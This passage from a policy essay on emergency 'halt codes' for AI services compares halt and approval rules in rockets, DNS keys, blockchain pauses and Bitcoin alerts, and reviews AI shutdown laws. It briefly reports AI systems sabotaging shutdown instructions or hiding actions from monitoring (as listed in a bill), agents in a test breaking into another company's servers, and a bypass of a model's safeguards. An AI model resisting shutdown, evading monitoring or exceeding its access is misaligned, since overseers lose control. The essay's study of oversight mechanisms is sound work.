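If each of the 12 riders had independently had a 40% chance of failing to act, the chance that all of them failed would have been 0.4^12, or about 1 in 60,000. For that chance to reach 50%, still assuming independence, each rider would need a failure rate of about 94%. Either the riders were far less likely to act than the 40% figure implies, or their failures had a common cause. Each may have failed to notice the button, assumed that help was coming, or taken the others' behaviour as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong.

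But people know about this case because it went so badly, so it can't show how often bystanders fail. Perez cites a study of security footage by Philpot and colleagues, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. On 31 July 2026, a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator, and another rider pressed the stop button, according to Elevator World (2026). WHDH (2026), a local television station, reports that this rider was just ahead of her. The woman whose clothing caught hurt her hand. The rider who pressed the button was closer to the accident than most of the people in February, and may also have heard about the earlier death.

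The city of Cambridge has a deep station on the same line, and its *Escalator Safety* (2026) tells riders to look for the stop buttons before they step on. The accident supports giving trustees drills and clear responsibility, but it can't show how much either would reduce their failure rate.

Perez also uses the escalator to illustrate the opposite error. Anyone can press the button without cause, and a sudden stop can injure people on the steps. Transit authorities evidently accept that risk to have a button that works without a key.

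### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The US Federal Communications Commission's report, published that April, found that a supervisor had begun an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recorded drill message started with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill". The employee later said he had believed the attack was real. He had to click through a confirmation prompt to send the alert, but did not need a second person's approval.

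This was an alert, not a halt, but it is a clear example of a false alarm under a 1-of-n rule. His colleagues had heard the same recording and understood that it was a drill, so a second person would probably have refused to send the warning. The agency later introduced a two-person rule. The incident is reasonable evidence for raising k when one person's misunderstanding can frighten more than a million people.

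The missile-warning accident is weaker evidence for requiring two halt codes. Without a count of the drills that went well, one accident doesn't show how often employees make this mistake. A missile warning also has to reach people within minutes, and the case doesn't show what would happen if a real attack came while the second person was away from their desk. In a less careful group, the same confusing recording might have misled both people.

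The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones because it had no message ready for a false alarm. The governor learned of the mistake within minutes but was slow to announce it on Twitter, and later admitted that he hadn't known his login details. An operator that gives several people the power to halt should prepare a message explaining a false halt, and make sure sending it doesn't depend on one person remembering a password.

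### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company, a technician had installed new trading software on seven servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, old code on the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. The company's system sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

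Knight's staff had the authority and access that administrator control relies on, but they tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which started the old code there too and increased the losses. Technical knowledge can make people slower to stop a system because they keep thinking they are about to fix it. A trustee who can only halt the system isn't tempted to try fixing it first.

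Speed also mattered, because losses averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, waiting 25 minutes for several signers to gather would have cost roughly $250 million. A halt wouldn't have prevented all the losses, since Knight would still have had to sell the unwanted shares it had already bought.

The case can't show that an outside trustee would have done better. A trustee watching the stock market would have seen strange prices without knowing which broker was causing them. Knight's own systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, and they would probably have meant nothing to a trustee either. An operator that wants its trustees to act in time should send them a few plainly worded alarms, with an instruction such as "If nobody has answered this within five minutes, halt the service."

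## How other critical systems divide the power to stop or act

Organisations that run other dangerous systems usually require several people to agree to an action that is dangerous to take, such as launching a nuclear missile, but let one person take an action that is dangerous to delay, such as stopping an escalator. This rule is less helpful when stopping also does harm, as with a rocket carrying astronauts or a service that holds people's savings.

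### Joint approval to act

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a secret so that any k of n holders can recover it. For example, the line y = 7 + 3x can split the number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it. Keeping only remainders after division by 11, the three holders get the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). Any two of these points determine the line, whose value at x = 0 is 7, but one point alone is compatible with every possible secret.

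An operator could split a single halt code among five trustees this way but would gain little. The trustees would have to bring their shares together during the emergency, and whoever combined them would know the whole code. It is simpler to give each trustee a separate code and have the server count the codes it receives.

The internet's root key is a much better candidate for joint control. Digital signatures let a computer check that the address a DNS server gives for a website is genuine, and the chain of signatures ends in this one key. Anyone who could use it alone could pass off false addresses as genuine almost anywhere. Replacing a misused key would also be slow, because software around the world has to be updated to trust the new key before the old one can be retired. The first replacement, in October 2018, came a year later than planned.

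The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps copies of the key in protected hardware at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven "Crypto Officers". Under IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8*, three of the seven must take part before anyone can use the key, and they must come from separate organisations with no ties to the bodies that run the root. A different group of seven helps restore the system from backups, which requires five of them, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*.

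The officers meet at ceremonies. IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure v3.7* lists separate ceremony roles for an administrator, a safe controller and several witnesses. Each officer brings a key that opens a safe deposit box containing the smartcard that helps activate the hardware. In February 2020, staff in California discovered shortly before a ceremony that they couldn't open one of the safes. A locksmith had to drill it open, and the ceremony took place four days late. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers from travelling, so several sent in their box keys and let staff use the cards on their behalf.

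Neither problem interrupted the internet, because IANA prepares its signatures before it needs them. The delayed ceremony produced signatures for April to June, and the one during the pandemic produced enough for nine months. Requiring joint approval causes little trouble when an organisation can collect the approvals early. Optimism applied the same idea to an emergency stop with its pre-signed pauses. The signers signed a pause in advance, and one person could then send it.

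Nuclear codes also require people to act together. A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from working until somebody enters the right code. At American missile bases, a launch also requires two officers. These codes enable a weapon rather than stop it, so losing a code leaves the weapon unusable, much as losing a start password keeps an AI system switched off.

People who fear delay may undermine such controls. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had left the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

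Nobody can stop a nuclear missile by code after launch, because only test missiles carry a device that can destroy them in flight. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed that nuclear powers add the device to operational missiles, so that they could destroy any launched by accident or without authorisation. But an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy a whole attack in the air, so the owner could no longer rely on the missiles. A halt code for an AI service is easier to accept because the operator can restart the service if a thief uses the code.

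### Stopping with a single credential

A friend who holds an OpenPGP revocation certificate can disable the owner's encryption key without anyone else's help. GnuPG, a widely used OpenPGP program, has created such a certificate automatically with each new key since version 2.1. It puts a colon before the certificate's first line, and the file does nothing until somebody removes it. This is a simple protection against accidents that doesn't require a second person.

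The owner can't cancel a revocation certificate that a friend already holds, or restore the key after the friend has published the certificate. Choosing the wrong friend can therefore do serious harm, but mostly to the owner who made the choice. When a trustee halts an AI service by mistake, it harms customers who had no part in choosing the trustee.

Publication also doesn't stop everyone at once, because a correspondent's software may keep using the old key until it next checks for updates. The friend gets no confirmation that the software has stopped, whereas a halt server can check every worker machine.

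Rockets are a closer comparison. At American launch sites, a flight control officer can destroy a rocket that threatens people on the ground. The officer traditionally works for the launch range, not the company or agency flying the rocket, and so has the kind of independence a trustee is supposed to have. Before the flight, the range decides where the rocket may safely go. If the rocket is about to leave that area, the officer sends one command to arm the explosives and then another to fire them. On the Space Shuttle, the arming command also turned on a warning light in the cockpit.

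Because any radio operator could try to imitate the officer, the receivers respond only to secret codes. One older American system used messages of 11 characters, each made from two of seven audio tones. Seven tones give 21 pairs, so there are at most

21^11 ≈ 3.5 × 10^14

messages, or about 48 bits. That would be too short for halt codes that stay live for years on a page shared by many customers, but an attacker has only a few minutes to guess the code for a rocket. Once the rocket is safely in orbit, the range can switch the receivers off, so the power to destroy it ends when the reason for it does.

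The officer has used this power both correctly and by mistake. When the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and the officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. In May 2017, safety staff ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after four minutes because they had stopped receiving reliable position data. The company later concluded that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor had misconfigured the ground equipment. A second officer with the same data would probably have agreed to end the flight.

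A valid command may also fail to stop the rocket promptly. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, an automatic system set off the explosives as intended, but the vehicle tumbled for about another 40 seconds before it broke up. Since 2017, SpaceX has also relied on onboard computers to decide whether to destroy its Falcon 9 rockets, partly because a computer reacts faster than a person on the ground.

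### Pausing a blockchain project

Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, added an emergency stop because it planned to give at least two days' notice of anything its administrators did, according to OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm that reviewed the change. The notice would let users withdraw their money if the administrators turned malicious, but it would also prevent honest administrators from protecting users for two days after discovering a serious bug. Compound therefore created a "pause guardian" that could switch off four functions immediately.

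Compound and the projects that copied its software differ on who can lift a pause. The 2019 guardian could lift one itself. In the later versions described in Gauntlet's *Guide to protocol risk controls*, the guardian can only pause, and the project has to restore the functions through its normal voting process. In the current version, described in Compound's *Governance*, one command switches five functions on or off, and both the guardian and the voting system may use it. A thief who controlled the guardian could therefore undo a genuine pause.

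The guardian is a "multisig", an account that needs signatures from several people. For years its signers had no defined procedures, according to *Formalizing the Community Multisig* (cylon, PGov and RexShinka, 2025). The new rules included checks that the signers were real people and regular tests of how quickly they could sign. *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) extended the arrangement to the end of 2026, with a drill every quarter and $1,500 a month for each of seven signers. Two security companies sign without this payment. At the same rate, five halt-code trustees would cost $90,000 a year, which would be much harder for a small agent service to afford than for a large AI company.

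Besides pausing Compound, these signers can cancel proposals they consider malicious and let chosen accounts make proposals without owning the usual number of tokens. Someone who took over enough of their keys would gain the power to pause Compound and some influence over its decisions.

Compound used its pause in November 2025. Omelchenko reports in *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* that the market price of a token called sdeUSD had fallen to $0.86 while Compound's price feed still showed $1.06. Borrowers could offer the token as security for more than it was worth and leave Compound with the loss. On Gauntlet's advice, Compound blocked withdrawals and new loans in three markets but still let people repay loans and add security. It reopened two of the markets the next day. By then deUSD, the token behind sdeUSD, had fallen from about a dollar to less than three cents,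 so the pause looks justified.

It still hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, couldn't withdraw money they had put into Compound through another company. They regained access only after a vote took effect on the evening of 6 November, according to Ledger's *Earn* (2025). Halting an AI service that other companies have built into their products could cut off those companies' customers in the same way.

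Getting several people to sign takes time even when the signers know what to do. OpenZeppelin describes a simulated attack on Compound that drained around $650,000 to $700,000. The team confirmed the attack, started an incident document and assigned roles, and the signers began preparing a pause. A single holder could have paused first and documented the incident afterwards.

Developers disagree about whether one signature should be enough to pause a smart contract. In *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a discussion on OpenZeppelin's forum, the first participant preferred two signatures, with two people always on call. He argued that an attacker could time a pause to hurt a particular person. Another participant suggested that one person should be able to pause but at least two should have to agree to resume. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin*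 recommends a similar split for its lending system, where a single account may pause quickly but only a multisig should resume. Idle Finance, however, required three of six signers for its pause guardian, according to Gro DAO's *Study of Emergency Multi Sigs*.

### What expiry did at Lido

Lido's main GateSeal also needed three of six signers to trigger a pause, which ended automatically. Each seal expired after one use, or within a year if nobody had used it.

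According to Lido, nobody triggered a GateSeal in three years. This is some evidence that false halts are rare, but three years is a short record. If false halts happened at random an average of once a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The record also provides no evidence of how the committee would perform in a real emergency.

Replacing a seal took more work than using one, because Lido had to deploy a new contract and hold two votes each time. The developers made this annoying on purpose, so that token holders would eventually pay for a better solution. Four Pillars, a research firm, points out another drawback, which is that if the committee used a GateSeal covering eight contracts to pause only two of them, the seal expired and couldn't pause the other six later.

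CircuitBreaker, which Lido put to a vote in May 2026, fixes both problems. Pausing one contract uses up the committee's power over only that contract, and CircuitBreaker has no expiry date. Instead, the committee must send a routine "heartbeat" message at least once a year to show that it can still act. If it misses the deadline, it loses its power, which only another vote can restore.

This removes abandoned credentials, but it can leave a contract with nobody able to pause it. CircuitBreaker's final check is a more useful feature for a halt-code operator to copy. Lido explains that after ordering a pause, CircuitBreaker reads the contract's state and cancels the whole transaction if the contract isn't paused, so the committee doesn't waste its one attempt.

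Lido requires more agreement for a longer pause. Under Lido's *LIP-28*, a separate committee can make a GateSeal's temporary pause indefinite if five of its six members agree. The higher threshold makes sense because an indefinite pause could leave people without their money for months, which is much worse than the nuisance of a few days without withdrawals.

A reader in Lido's forum asked how long a project without central control could justify relying on an emergency committee. The answer was "as long as the protocol can fail faster than governance can respond." AI agents can do damage faster than a company can hold a meeting, so the same argument supports letting one person halt them.

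### MakerDAO's costly shutdown

MakerDAO, now called Sky, runs a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar. Its emergency shutdown ended the system rather than pausing it, leaving people to claim the assets that backed their money. A single burglar should not be able to trigger a shutdown with those consequences.

MakerDAO therefore required a large deposit of MKR, the token that also gave its owners votes. When the total reached a threshold, anyone could start the shutdown. An older guide, *Emergency Shutdown*, gives the threshold as 50,000 MKR. Depositors lost their tokens for good whether or not the shutdown happened. Other owners could vote to compensate them but didn't have to.

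The deposit discouraged frivolous shutdowns, but it couldn't deter somebody who expected to make more from a shutdown than they deposited. An attacker might bet that MKR's price would fall and then use the shutdown to make it fall. Honest people who believed an emergency was real but owned too few tokens could also lose their whole deposit without stopping anything.

The shutdown was partly a defence against a malicious majority of voters, yet a majority could vote to disable it. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* warns that a small first deposit might alert the majority, which could then disable the shutdown before others joined in. The page advises opponents to coordinate beforehand, preferably without revealing their names or how much they have collected. Halt-code trustees face a similar risk if an administrator who can revoke the codes hears about their plans.

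In May 2025, Sky (2025) published a proposal to MakerDAO's voters that included setting the deposit threshold for the shutdown to infinity, so that no deposit could trigger it any longer. Sky now lists the shutdown as deprecated. The change shows how easily the ordinary decision-makers can remove a check on their own power. It isn't evidence that a majority wanted to silence a minority, because the proposal was part of a move from MKR to a new voting token.

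### Bitcoin's shared alert key

In August 2010 someone exploited a bug to create billions of bitcoins from nothing. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, hastily added an alert system that could broadcast warnings to everyone who ran the software, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Alert system*. A warning was valid if the sender had signed it with one particular private key. In the earliest versions, a valid warning also blocked commands for sending bitcoins, so the key worked much like a halt code for the whole network. Later versions only displayed the message.

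Nakamoto never sent an alert, but other holders of the key did. Bitcoin Wiki lists 12 between 2012 and 2014. Most told users to install a new version of the software. In March 2013, when the network had split into two incompatible records of who owned what, an alert told people using version 0.8 to stop mining (adding new blocks of transactions).

Everyone who could send Bitcoin alerts had the same key. *Alert retirement* (2016) explains that Bitcoin's developers gave the key to new colleagues but couldn't take it away from those who left. They also couldn't tell who had sent an alert. In *Completing the retirement of the alert system*, Maxwell (2016) worried that somebody might send a false alert to damage another holder's reputation. He also had good reason to think the key had leaked. A developer had given it to Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange. Intruders later broke into the exchange's systems,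 and Japanese police seized its chief executive's equipment.

Maxwell also objected that some people treated the key as a sign that its holders governed Bitcoin. One developer had wanted to use it to control transaction fees, and an employee of another company to change the mining difficulty. An operator that gives trustees halt codes should expect similar suggestions, perhaps that the trustees should also approve new models. Trustees have less scope to take on such roles if their codes can only stop a service.

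Retiring the key took much longer than deleting a hash, because its public counterpart was built into software on computers that the developers didn't control, and some businesses had programmed their systems to shut down when an alert appeared. The developers removed alerts from new versions, prepared a final message that was supposed to override all others and waited for people to upgrade. In July 2018 they published the private key. Bishop (2018) explains in *Alert key disclosure* that this made secret copies of the key worthless, because a signature that anyone can produce proves nothing. An operator can't safely deal with a leaked halt code this way, because publishing it would let anyone stop the service.

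While preparing to publish the key, the developers discovered that it could do more than display messages. Old software kept every alert in memory without limit, so someone with the key could send enough of them to crash it. An attacker could also cancel the final alert, which was supposed to be permanent, because the software let a new alert cancel older ones before checking whether an older one had blocked it. A halt server could have the same bug if it acted on a restart order before checking whether the sender was allowed to clear the latch.

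### When stopping does harm

Destroying a rocket is dangerous, which is a reason to require joint approval, but waiting is also dangerous, which is a reason to let one person decide. Launch ranges therefore set the limits of a safe flight in advance. Experts can spend weeks agreeing on those limits, and one officer or a computer then applies them in seconds. An operator and its trustees could likewise agree beforehand that certain events, such as agents attacking another company's servers, always justify a halt.

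Some harmful shutdowns allow more time for a decision. In October 2019 the Californian utility PG&E cut off more than 700,000 customers because strong winds might have brought down power lines and started wildfires. A power cut can endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. But the forecasts gave managers time to discuss where to cut the power and to warn the people affected, so PG&E didn't need to let one employee decide alone.

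In other cases the number of approvals makes no difference, because the shutdown itself is unsafe. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent control rods into the reactor. Because of a design fault, the rods briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core, and the power surged within seconds. Requiring a second operator's approval would not have helped, since that operator would have had no reason to object. Preventing the surge required safer rods. Similarly, an AI agent that could be halted halfway through moving a hospital's records must have a safe point at which to stop.

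When extra approval could prevent a mistake, the choice depends on how quickly damage accumulates. Suppose trustee A can halt a service now or wait T minutes for a second person's view. Let q be the probability of a real emergency, F the cost of a false halt, s the share of false halts the second person would prevent, and D the damage per minute in a real emergency. Waiting is cheaper on average when

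(1 − q)·s·F > q·D·T

In an illustrative case, an emergency has a 50% chance of being real, a false halt costs $50,000 and a second person would prevent 80% of mistakes. If waiting for B takes 25 minutes, about as long as Lido's drill, A should halt alone once the damage exceeds $1,600 a minute. If A can reach B by telephone in three minutes, the threshold is about $13,000 a minute. At Knight Capital's losses of $10 million a minute, even a quarter of a second would be too long to wait. The formula leaves out the chance that B never answers, which is another reason for A to act alone.

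If a hospital depends on the service and a false halt would cost $5 million, the threshold for a 25-minute wait rises to $160,000 a minute. Requiring two codes for a complete shutdown could then be sensible. One code could still limit the service to a few functions the hospital had approved in advance, much as Compound kept accepting repayments during its pause. This works only if those functions can't continue the damage that alarmed A.

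The simple rule therefore needs an addition. One person should be able to order a stop that is quick and easy to undo, but a longer or more harmful stop should need more agreement if there is time to get it. When there won't be time, people should agree on the conditions beforehand and let one holder act on them. For the agent service in the running example, where a false halt wastes a few hours, the rule still requires only one code.

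### The systems compared

| System | What the credential does | Who must act | How holders lose the power | Who can reverse the action | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS root key | Signs the keys that protect internet addresses | 3 of 7 officers | IANA replaces an officer | IANA, by slowly introducing a new key | Regular ceremonies; a broken safe delayed one by four days in 2020 |
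| Nuclear codes | Enable a weapon | Two officers at American missile bases, after an authorised order | The military changes the codes | Nobody after launch | No wartime use |
| OpenPGP revocation certificate | Disables an encryption key | One holder | The owner can't cancel a copy | Nobody; the owner needs a new key | No known count |
| Rocket destruction | Destroys a rocket in flight | One officer, or a computer | The range switches off the receivers | Nobody | Destroyed *Challenger*'s boosters in 1986; ended a healthy Electron flight in 2017 |
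| Compound's pause guardian | Pauses up to five functions | Several signers | Token holders appoint another guardian | The guardian or a vote | Paused three markets in November 2025 |
| MakerDAO's shutdown | Ended the whole system | Owners of enough MKR, at one time 50,000 | A vote disarmed the shutdown | Nobody; users would have needed a new system | Deprecated after a 2025 proposal to disable it |
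| Lido's GateSeal | Pauses chosen contracts for up to 14 days | 3 of 6 signers for the main seal | The seal expires after one use or within a year | A vote, or the end of the pause | No use in three years |
| Bitcoin's alert key | Sent warnings; at first also blocked payments | Any holder of the shared key | Users had to install new software | Any holder could cancel an alert | 12 alerts from 2012 to 2014; developers published the key in 2018 |
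| Halt code in the running example | Stops an AI agent service | Any 1 of 5 trustees | The code works once; revocation follows the registrar's rules | The administrator and two trustees | No known use |

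## Who may stop an AI system under law and company rules

The operator in the running example can give trustee A a halt code by contract, much as it can give a cleaning company a key to the building. No AI law appears to forbid or require this. Perez notes that the authority to stop a system can come from a contract as well as a statute.

A should get the operator's permission in writing. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to send a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and "damage" includes making a system unavailable. Halting the service might therefore be an attack unless the operator has consented. The contract should state that A may halt the service in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false, and that this consent lasts until the registrar revokes the code under the agreed rules. Otherwise an administrator could withdraw consent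 by telephone during an emergency, and A would not know whether using a working code was a crime.

The consent covers only the operator's own systems. If the agents run on a cloud company's machines or use another company's model, the operator's contracts with those companies must allow the halt server to send them orders.

### What stopped AI systems in the past

Perez drew his incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 entries to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Screening removed 187 entries in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

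| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

Perez counts an action as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall hit a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay does count, because Tay was still producing racist posts.

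In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but in 506 nobody had the legal or institutional authority for it, and in 126 the technology was missing. Halt codes could help with the 340 by giving more people the chance to act. They would help with only some of the 506, because many involve deepfakes and similar content that spreads across platforms, and no single operator's code would stop it.

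The figures for agentic systems are less encouraging. A stop was possible but absent in 35 incidents. In 30 of those, the technology was lacking, so a halt code alone wouldn't have helped. Fifteen of the 30 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents like those in the running example. Six incidents are far too few to predict how well halt codes would work.

Using language models to code the incidents adds some uncertainty. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed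 and changed the coding in five, so two models can make the same mistake.

He has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, and that split depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The finding that most reported harms were not stopped is more secure, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share from 80% to about 86%. But failures that were stopped quietly are less likely to reach the database, so 80% isn't an estimate for AI failures in general.

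### Laws on stopping AI

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for stopping a system in operation. California's act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

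Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing a halt code. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider has to build this in, and the deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns the overseers. No public authority can use the button. The act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may restart the system.

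A halt page could plausibly count as a "similar procedure". The act doesn't limit overseers to employees, so a deployer could probably assign the role to an outside individual. However, it expects overseers to understand the system and interpret its output, and a trustee who can only stop the system may be unable to do that. A deployer should therefore appoint trustees in addition to its ordinary overseers. Many agent services won't be high-risk under the act, which reserves that category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

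In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no dedicated organisation supports it. Under Vietnam's law, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the responsible agencies can also require a suspension.

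None of these laws mentions an outside private holder. A trustee can still help a company comply with them, for instance by stopping a service when the company's staff are unreachable, but the company remains responsible.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create the first American power to order the shutdown of a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would cover systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover the small agent service in the running example.

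Each covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts. The response must be proportionate, so the secretary might start by slowing the system down.

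The company would then have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would check that the company had complied, but the government would hold no credential. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, so an intruder at the department couldn't use a master switch to stop every large model.

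A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the larger fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $36.5 billion a year, the same fine would be a fifth of daily revenue, which might not deter a company that expected to win in court.

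The bill might not have covered either of the events its sponsors cite. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names the Hugging Face break-in and the June withdrawal of two Anthropic models. A covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, but the break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers. In the Anthropic case, the government complained that people could bypass the model's safeguards, which isn't clearly on the bill's list of covered incidents.

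The power is also slow for an emergency. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the secretary could act only after one had happened. A trustee could halt a service much sooner and on weaker evidence. The bill doesn't mention trustees, so a covered company could appoint them. But if the secretary had ordered the halt, the company and its trustees couldn't lawfully clear the latch without the secretary's agreement.

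According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, two departments could give a company different orders about the same model.

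### California's expert panel

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier shutdown bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. He worried that the bill could stifle innovation and also thought that the smaller models it exempted could be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026).

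On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a new review. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that officials and outside experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, and that the order did not require companies to install anything. The panel had four members, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Gillian Hadfield, who has written on licensing private AI regulators.

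The panel recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also wanted developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Like a drill, a demonstration would be better than a written promise.

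These are recommendations, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December. A federal law could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since published a summary in which more protective state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text matching it has followed.

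### The June 2026 withdrawal

The American government has already caused a company to stop two AI models without a dedicated law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5.

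Three days later, Perez says, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for every foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. According to an Axios headline he cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute.

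Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

Stopping the models was technically easy because Anthropic controlled access to them and had a strong reason to comply, so the directive is a poor test of halt codes. It does show how crude a stop can be, since it was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, as a halt code would have done.

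The affair also shows why the conditions for restarting should be set before a stop. The directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic had to prove. Perez recommends that an emergency order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority justifies a renewal, and name who decides whether the conditions for restarting are met. A trustee can't provide all of this during an emergency, but the operator and its trustees can agree on most of it when they sign the contract.

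### Company boards and committees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors, which is a different job from holding halt codes. It is a legal trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. A large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the members' consent. To stop a model at night, the trust would have to persuade the directors it had elected. They would have to win a board vote or persuade the chief executive, who would then have to reach an administrator. Anthropic hasn't described any credential that would let a member stop a model directly.

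OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, can hold back a new model. This committee too can only decide, and OpenAI's staff would still have to carry out the order. The automated shutdown that OpenAI told Congress it was building after the Hugging Face break-in would work faster, but the company has not announced any plan to let outsiders trigger it.

Company safety policies focus on unreleased models. According to Perez, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or withholding deployment, but none provides for halting a model already in use. In August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls. It kept developing the model in isolated test environments. Microsoft's general AI standard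 is more practical in one respect, because it calls for developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every user.

Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The accord recommends internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it contains no provision for stopping an AI system.

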